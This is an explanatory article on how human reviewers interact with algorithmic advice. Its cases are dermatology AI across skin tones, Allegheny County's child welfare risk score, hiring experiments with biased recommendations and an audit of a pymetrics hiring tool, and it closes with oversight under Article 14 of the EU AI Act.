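To try out the idea, the researchers trained five neural networks on HAM10000 and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, 107 showing lighter skin (types I to III) and 58 showing darker skin (types IV to VI). The most accurate network's precision, the share of lesions flagged as malignant that were malignant, was 90% for lighter skin, 48% for darker skin and 78% for the whole test set. PR was therefore about +12 points for lighter skin and −30 for darker skin.

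Most of this gap in precision arises because cancer was more common among the test set's lesions on lighter skin. The published rates imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 19 of the 58 on darker skin. Precision falls when cancer is rarer, even if a model makes mistakes at the same rate. If both groups had the lighter group's share of cancers, precision for darker skin would be 84%, 5 points below that for lighter skin. If both had the darker group's share, precision for lighter skin would fall to 60%, 12 points above that for darker skin. The network's errors therefore account for roughly 5 to 12 of the 41 points.

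Morales-Forero and colleagues also describe low precision as a greater risk of classifying cancers as benign, when it means more false alarms. The network missed 11% of cancers on lighter skin and 21% (four of 19) on darker skin, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The case study is therefore weaker than the idea behind it. A dataset might be good enough for patients in Vienna but fail those in Bogotá, and only a test on local patients would reveal this. The test would need recorded skin tones, which HAM10000 lacks, and far more than 19 cancers in the smaller group, since 19 gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. It would also need to compare rates of missed cancers and false alarms instead of precision, because precision can differ between groups just because cancer is more common in one of them.

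### How accurate doctors were without help

Good predictions for the local population do not guarantee good decisions. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment that recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. The main results use the first ten diagnoses from each of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors who completed at least ten and passed an attention check.

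The experiment used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of eight conditions, including atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), Lyme disease, secondary syphilis and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. Skin types V and VI appeared in 32% of the images, a much larger share than in most datasets. Three dermatologists reviewed each image and its diagnosis, but the labels did not come from biopsies, which doctors do not usually need to diagnose most of these diseases.

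Doctors entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with the most likely first. Dermatologists included the correct disease 38% of the time and primary care doctors 19%. These figures are low partly because the doctors had no list to choose from and could not examine the patient or ask about symptoms.

In this study, both groups were less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on light skin (types I to IV). When only the first diagnosis was counted, the difference was 5 percentage points for dermatologists and 3 for primary care doctors. For dermatologists, it was much larger for some diseases, including Lyme disease (20 points) and atopic dermatitis (18 points). The Lyme rash that textbooks describe as a red or pink bull's-eye can look brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin.

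Primary care doctors' experience seemed to matter, since those who saw mostly or only White patients were 7 percentage points less likely to include the right disease among their diagnoses when the skin was dark. Dermatologists looking at the photographs also recommended biopsies less often on dark skin for the lymphoma, which can be fatal, and more often for atopic dermatitis, which rarely needs one.

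### How accurate they were with an assistant

Doctors gave their own diagnoses, then saw an AI assistant's suggestion if it differed from theirs. They could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their first diagnosis. The assistant was a neural network that Groh and colleagues had trained further on 31,219 varied images of skin disease, because there was evidence that diverse data can narrow the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. For the eight main diseases, it correctly diagnosed 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of the images of light skin.

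| Result on the eight main diseases | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, without help | 27% | 13% |
| First diagnosis correct, with the assistant | 36% | 22% |
| Any listed diagnosis correct, without help | 37% | 17% |
| Any listed diagnosis correct, with the assistant | 60% | 47% |
| Gap between light and dark skin | No significant change | 5 points wider |

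The assistant's suggestion could be a fourth entry on the list of diagnoses, but the extra place hardly affected the results. When the suggestion replaced the third diagnosis instead, the figures of 60% and 47% each fell by only one percentage point.

Groh and colleagues gave some doctors an improved version of the assistant, made by correcting a random 65% of its mistakes. With this version, primary care doctors chose the right first diagnosis more often than dermatologists working alone. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with it less than 2% of the time.

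But the assistant helped primary care doctors less with dark-skinned patients. Their share of correct first diagnoses rose by 9 points on average, and the gain was 5 points smaller on dark skin. Since about a third of the images showed dark skin, this implies gains of roughly 11 points on light skin (from about 14% to 25%) and 6 points on dark skin (from about 11% to 17%).

The evidence that dermatologists responded differently from primary care doctors is less firm. The change in the gap differed between the two groups by about 4 points when only the first diagnosis counted, which was not statistically significant, and by 8 points when any listed diagnosis counted, which was significant. The result for primary care doctors could also differ in a clinic, where they would know the patient's history and could see the skin in better light.

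### How an even-handed assistant produces uneven decisions

A doctor's accuracy with help depends on more than the assistant's accuracy. Let d be the share of cases the doctor gets right alone and a the share the assistant gets right. Let p be the chance that a doctor who is wrong adopts a correct suggestion, and q the chance that a doctor who is right switches to a wrong one. If the doctor and the assistant make their mistakes independently:

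accuracy with help = d + (1 − d) × a × p − d × (1 − a) × q

Since q was very small in the experiment, the last term has little effect on the result. The table applies the rest of the formula to primary care doctors, using an accuracy of 57% for the assistant in both groups. The adoption rates are hypothetical, chosen to make the results match the estimates above.

| Per 100 patients | Light skin | Dark skin |
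|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 14 | 11 |
| Doctor wrong and assistant right | 49 | 51 |
| Correct suggestions that the doctor puts first | 22% | 11% |
| Extra correct diagnoses | 11 | 6 |
| Doctor right with help | 25 | 17 |

If the doctors had adopted 22% of the correct suggestions for both groups, the gap would have narrowed from 3 points to about 2.6, because an equally good assistant can correct more mistakes where doctors are less accurate.

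The assistant's mistakes may not be independent of the doctors', but this alone cannot explain the result. Doctors working alone correctly diagnosed only 11% of dark-skinned patients. Even if the assistant was also right about all of those patients, it would still have been right about another 46 or so in every 100 whom the doctors had misdiagnosed. On light skin, that number could not have been higher than 57. If the estimated gains are accurate, primary care doctors must therefore have acted on correct suggestions less often when the skin was dark.

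Groh and colleagues suggest that the assistant prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about what to rule out on dark skin. A doctor who expects Lyme disease to cause a red ring might reject a correct suggestion because the rash is brown. The same doctor might accept a wrong suggestion for another patient because they see nothing in the picture that clearly rules it out. When the suggestion and all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, primary care doctors still put the suggestion first 14% of the time, compared with 10% for dermatologists.

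Small details of the software also influenced the doctors. They used the button for changing their first diagnosis 9 percentage points less often when it was at the bottom of the list instead of the top. With the button at the bottom, dermatologists' first diagnoses were 12 points less accurate, and primary care doctors' were 7 points less accurate.

Some assistants also highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* tested two large models and found that the highlights could be equally reliable for light and dark skin or not, depending on the model and how researchers measured reliability. A misleading highlight could therefore cause a doctor to misjudge good advice. People who review child welfare calls and job applications must also decide when to trust a model, often with less chance than doctors of learning whether they were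 right.

### Later studies

In a later experiment, by contrast, a model designed to be fair across skin tones improved its users' accuracy and reduced the differences in accuracy between skin tones. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (revised version in *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The public judged whether moles were cancerous, while the doctors listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

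The two experiments used different models and presented the advice differently, and either difference could have changed how doctors responded. Groh and colleagues tested more than twice as many primary care doctors, but their estimate of the wider gap is imprecise. Together the studies suggest that an even-handed assistant can narrow or widen the gap depending on how it fits into the doctor's work.

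Xu and colleagues also tested written explanations from a large language model. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a persuasive explanation made members of the public more likely to trust the assistant, whether the assistant was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker among doctors. If an assistant makes more mistakes on dark skin, persuasive explanations could do the most harm to dark-skinned people who use it without a doctor.

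Many models are still less accurate on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher for lighter skin (types I to III) than for darker skin (types IV to VI), and that it dropped substantially in community clinics and on smartphones. General chatbots can have the same problem. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a test in which an older model, ChatGPT-4o, was 71% accurate for melanoma on types I and II and 42% accurate on types V and VI. The model detected all the melanomas on the lightest skin and 43% of those on the darkest skin, but the margins of error imply that these groups contained only about five and seven melanomas.

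### Whether a general gain justifies a wider gap

One answer is that the assistant should be used because it helps everyone. By the estimates above, it would help primary care doctors get the first diagnosis right for about 60 more of every 1,000 patients with dark skin and 110 more of every 1,000 with light skin. Withholding it would keep the gap smaller, but it would leave those 60 people with a wrong diagnosis. This would be a form of levelling down, since nobody with dark skin benefits when a light-skinned patient's disease goes unrecognised. The argument is especially strong where patients would otherwise get very little care. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an estimate that 3 billion people have inadequate access to treatment for skin disease.

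The opposing argument is that a wider gap can do harm even when diagnoses improve for both groups. Specialist appointments are limited, so if the assistant helps doctors recognise more serious disease on light skin, dark-skinned patients may wait longer for the same clinics. Their skin cancers already tend to be diagnosed at a later stage. An average over eight diseases could also hide one that the assistant makes doctors worse at diagnosing on dark skin. A health service also rarely has to choose between this assistant and none, because it could change how doctors use the assistant before introducing it widely.

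The case for using the assistant is therefore stronger in a clinic with no dermatologist than in a well-funded hospital that could correct the problem first. In either place, someone should check the accuracy of the doctors' final diagnoses by skin tone and by disease, because testing the assistant alone would have shown slightly higher accuracy on dark skin and raised no concern.

Groh and colleagues did not tell the doctors how accurate the assistant was, partly because doctors often lack this information in practice. Primary care doctors might be more willing to consider its suggestions for dark skin if they knew it was as accurate there as on light skin. Better training could also help, because 67% of the primary care doctors said they had not learned enough about diagnosing disease in patients with skin of colour. Until then, referral to a dermatologist offers some protection, and primary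 care doctors in the experiment already recommended it about 4 percentage points more often for dark skin. But dark-skinned patients would then more often face another appointment and a longer wait for treatment.

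## Child welfare calls and job applications reviewed with an algorithm's advice

People who review an algorithm's advice can remove some of its bias or adopt it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers see a risk score before they decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Their decisions differed less between Black and White children than decisions based on the score alone would have. In an online hiring experiment, people chose about evenly between White and other candidates without AI advice, but followed biased advice up to 90% of the time.

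### Records of families who use public services

When someone reports a concern about a child, call workers in Allegheny County either screen the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse or injury. Since August 2016, workers have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for most other reports.

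*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool. The tool's developers trained two models on all the reports the county had recorded between April 2010 and July 2014. One predicted whether someone would report the child again, and the other whether the child would enter foster care. The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, although a supervisor could override this.

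The tool uses the county's own records rather than a sample. These records cover child welfare cases, crime, publicly funded mental health care and, in the first version, public benefits. But they contain much more detail about people who use public services than about people who pay for private ones.

Suppose 20% of parents have a drug problem, whether they use public or private health care. The county has a record of 90% of the cases in public care and 20% of those in private care. Its data will then show a problem for 18 of every 100 parents in public care and 4 of every 100 in private care. Among parents with no recorded problem, about 2% of those in public care and 17% of those in private care do have a drug problem. Adding more families to the data would not change these percentages. A model that could tell who used private care might adjust for the difference on average, but it could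 not identify the parents whose problems the county had never recorded.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Six of the caseworkers and three of the supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history in public systems and too low if they had little. According to the county's documentation, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families without benefits. This addresses only part of the complaint because, as one supervisor pointed out, a family on benefits may also have more mental health or criminal records in the database. The tool's second version, introduced in November 2018, uses birth records and no longer uses public benefits data.

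The labels have a similar weakness, because a repeat report shows only that somebody called the hotline again, whether or not a child was neglected. If people report Black families more readily for the same behaviour, this label is biased, as cost was in the care study. One caseworker described a White 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The dentist knew this but had not reported the family, and the caseworker believed this was because the boy was White.

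### When the software displayed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault caused some database searches to return zero when the county had records. Workers therefore sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared both scores with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

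Workers took the tool into account. They still screened in about 45% of children overall, but the share among those who should have had a mandatory investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They also looked beyond the displayed score. Among children with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the children with underestimated scores whom they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

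Workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. But they had heard the allegation and could look up the county's records themselves, so they often had evidence of a risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all the children whom the software marked as mandatory to screen in, and still screened in 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, they did not clearly treat overestimated cases differently from correct ones. Overestimates can send investigators to families unnecessarily, and workers suspected that scores were too high for families who rely on public services. The software fault was easier to correct for than that suspected bias, because workers could find the information missing from the faulty scores in the county's database, but the database has no records of private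 therapy.

### How workers changed the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a simulated policy that screened in every child with a score of 15 or more. The county has never automated decisions in this way, but critics worry that it might. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and White children was 20 percentage points under the simulated policy and 9 under the workers' decisions.

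The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, and that some of the identification numbers they had used were unreliable. It sent them new data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation using that data. The table shows the share of children screened in.

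| | Black children | White children | Gap | Gap in original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |

The main result held in the new analysis, but the original finding that the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers did not. The new analysis found the score 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the score or the workers did better. The comparison is difficult anyway because an investigation changes what happens to a child afterwards. Workers were also trying to judge whether a child was safe, which differs from predicting another report or a foster placement.

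The gap narrowed because workers often disagreed with the score for children of both races, and Black children had high scores more often. The smaller gap therefore does not prove that workers corrected the score's treatment of Black families in particular. The figures in the original paper imply that workers screened in about 68% of Black children and 65% of White children with high scores, and 45% of Black children and 40% of White children with lower scores, so they were no more lenient towards Black families with similar scores. If they had screened in 67% of all children with high scores and 42% of the rest, regardless of race, the gap would have been about 5 points.

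Some of this disagreement is also an artefact, because Cheng and colleagues measured it against corrected scores, while workers sometimes saw faulty ones until December 2017.

The interviews suggest that workers had good reasons for many of their disagreements with the algorithm. In one case, a judge had asked the agency to investigate the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because an investigation could do nothing for a child in custody. Some workers said they allowed for possible racial bias in a report. Others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place in 2021, three years after the decisions that the researchers analysed.

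Researchers also disagree about whether the tool changed the racial gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant effect, and the re-analysed gap fell by less than a point. Rittenhouse (2026) and two co-authors who had helped to develop the tool found that it reduced disparities between Black and White children in screening and in removals from home. Their result is compatible with the finding that the score alone would have widened the gap, because the two studies make different comparisons.

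A score can help even if its own recommendations are unequal. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have reassured workers who would otherwise have expected more danger in Black families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) is more critical, noting the irony that call workers have had to mitigate the bias of a tool meant to improve decisions.

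### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how biased advice affects hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington experiment. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, participants read a job description and the résumés of five men. Two were White, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one was unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three men to interview, so anyone who rejected the unqualified man had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

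The researchers made the four qualified résumés about equally good and signalled race through names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association. Each participant chose once without advice and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias towards White candidates matched that of three real language models, and the researchers also tested bias in the opposite direction. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

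| AI advice | AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants' choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. For low-status jobs, they followed severe bias slightly less closely. They chose mostly White candidates 85% of the time when the advice favoured White candidates, and 14% of the time when it favoured candidates of other races. Even participants who called the advice poor were influenced by it.

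The design made the advice unusually powerful because the candidates were equally good. Participants had little other basis for choosing, and using a recommendation to break a tie seems harmless. A single decision also revealed little about the bias, since an unbiased system that picked two of the four qualified men at random would pick both White men one time in six. Professional recruiters might behave differently because they know the job and may have to justify their choices. But real reviewers also have limited time, and many of the candidates they compare are similar.

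First taking an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, made participants about 13 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

### Professionals who had been warned

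The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

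Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account or a "fair" one that did not. The generic system favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic and fair AI systems equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair system, their gender bias disappeared but their nationality bias remained.

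Biased advice can change group outcomes even when people rely on it only weakly, because it pushes many decisions in the same direction. People's reasons for ignoring the advice vary from case to case and do not necessarily cancel out the bias. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, and using AI did not change the size of that effect.

In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

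### A hiring tool that passes on average

Reviewers also need to know where a tool is biased, which an overall audit may not show. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each employer, the vendor, pymetrics, trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in the vendor's database. The model then either recommended each applicant or did not.

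US regulators use the "four-fifths rule" to look for discrimination. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models passed this test for every racial group, recommending 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

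An average can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. A tool recommends 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants for the warehouse jobs, but 40% of Black and 60% of White applicants for the finance jobs. Overall it recommends 55% of each group, but for finance jobs it recommends Black applicants at only 0.67 times the rate of White applicants. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, used a similar comparison in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

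When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. These figures account for the failures expected by chance across hundreds of positions. The failures also varied by occupation.

| Occupation | Positions that failed for Black applicants | Positions that failed for Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 16.7% | 11.5% |
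| Management | 14.7% | 0% |
| Business and financial | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Sales | 3.1% | 1.5% |

About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions that failed for their group. If the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people. The true numbers may be higher, because only 40% of applicants gave their race and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

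The results do not prove that any employer broke the law or that the rejected applicants would have done the job well. The researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased, according to Stanford University (2026). The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model, but this was not enough, possibly because applicants for a particular job differed from the people in the vendor's data. The choice of label may also have contributed, since the models learned to find people who resembled existing staff.

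Similar models can assess the same applicant repeatedly. The vendor reused a person's game results for 330 days, and 4% of those who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to reduce their chance of getting no recommendations to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

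Bommasani and colleagues do not know how employers used the models' recommendations, but they think human reviewers rarely saw the rejected applications. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, and the models rejected about 42% overall. Spending one minute on each of those roughly 1,000 rejections would take nearly 17 hours. A recruiter who reads only the recommended applications cannot reconsider anyone the model wrongly rejected.

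### What helps people disagree

The studies differ in more than their results.

| | Allegheny County | Washington experiment | Joint Research Centre experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Call workers and supervisors | Members of the public | Human resources and banking professionals |
| Information besides the advice | The allegation and county records | Résumés of similar quality | Six facts about each applicant |
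| Time | Enough to look up records and consult colleagues | Four minutes for five candidates | Twelve choices in an online experiment |
| Freedom to disagree | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Yes | Yes |

Everyone was free to disagree with the algorithm, so that freedom alone cannot explain why the call workers did better. The most plausible reason is that they knew things the score left out, especially the allegation itself. It may also have helped that a caseworker usually investigated the report and made a recommendation before running the tool, although the supervisor who made the final decision saw the score. However, the doctors in the skin disease experiment also gave their own diagnoses first, and generalists still used the assistant less effectively for patients with dark skin. No study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are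 uncertain.

Experience may also affect how closely workers follow the score. Many of the Allegheny workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would be as independent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without scores. An agency with high staff turnover could lose much of its ability to catch errors. To develop that ability, new workers could practise on past reports without seeing the score.

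A child welfare agency can make time for two people to discuss a difficult report, but an employer cannot do this for every application. The employer could instead have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the model's recommendation. This would reveal some of the model's mistakes, but it would help only the applicants in the sample.

Organisations should also record overrides by group and by direction. For job applications, they should record how often reviewers reject people the algorithm recommended and how often they accept people it rejected. A single override rate could hide the fact that a reviewer mostly overturns rejections for White applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest reviewing overrides for bias. Employers should compare these rates separately for each role, because combining roles could hide a problem, as it did in the Stanford study.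 New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let vendors combine data from different positions and employers.

### Article 14 and the limits of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, remain aware that people tend to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output or stop the system. *Better together*, a legal analysis, says the problems they must respond to may include unfairness. For hiring tools, these duties apply from December 2027, as do Article 10's rules on data.

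The evidence does not support relying on this kind of oversight alone to prevent discrimination. Allegheny shows that informed reviewers can keep a score from widening a racial gap. But the Joint Research Centre's participants met several of the article's conditions and still made discriminatory choices. They were professionals, saw how each characteristic affected the grade, knew that the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and could ignore it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the experiment, calls human oversight alone "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

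Keeping the reviewers still makes sense. Without the Allegheny workers, the racial gap would have been more than twice as large. Reviewers can also consider facts that no database contains, and they give people someone to complain to, which matters where appeals are as hard to use as they are in Kenya. But a company should still correct the model, even when a person reviews its advice. In the European experiment, removing gender from the model's inputs reduced gender bias more than warning people about the bias did.

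An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, argues that the law should require evidence that oversight works. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. A company could test its reviewers by giving them prepared cases, some with deliberately biased advice, and comparing their final decisions by group. Prepared cases can represent small and large groups equally, whereas live decisions may include too few people from a small group for this comparison.
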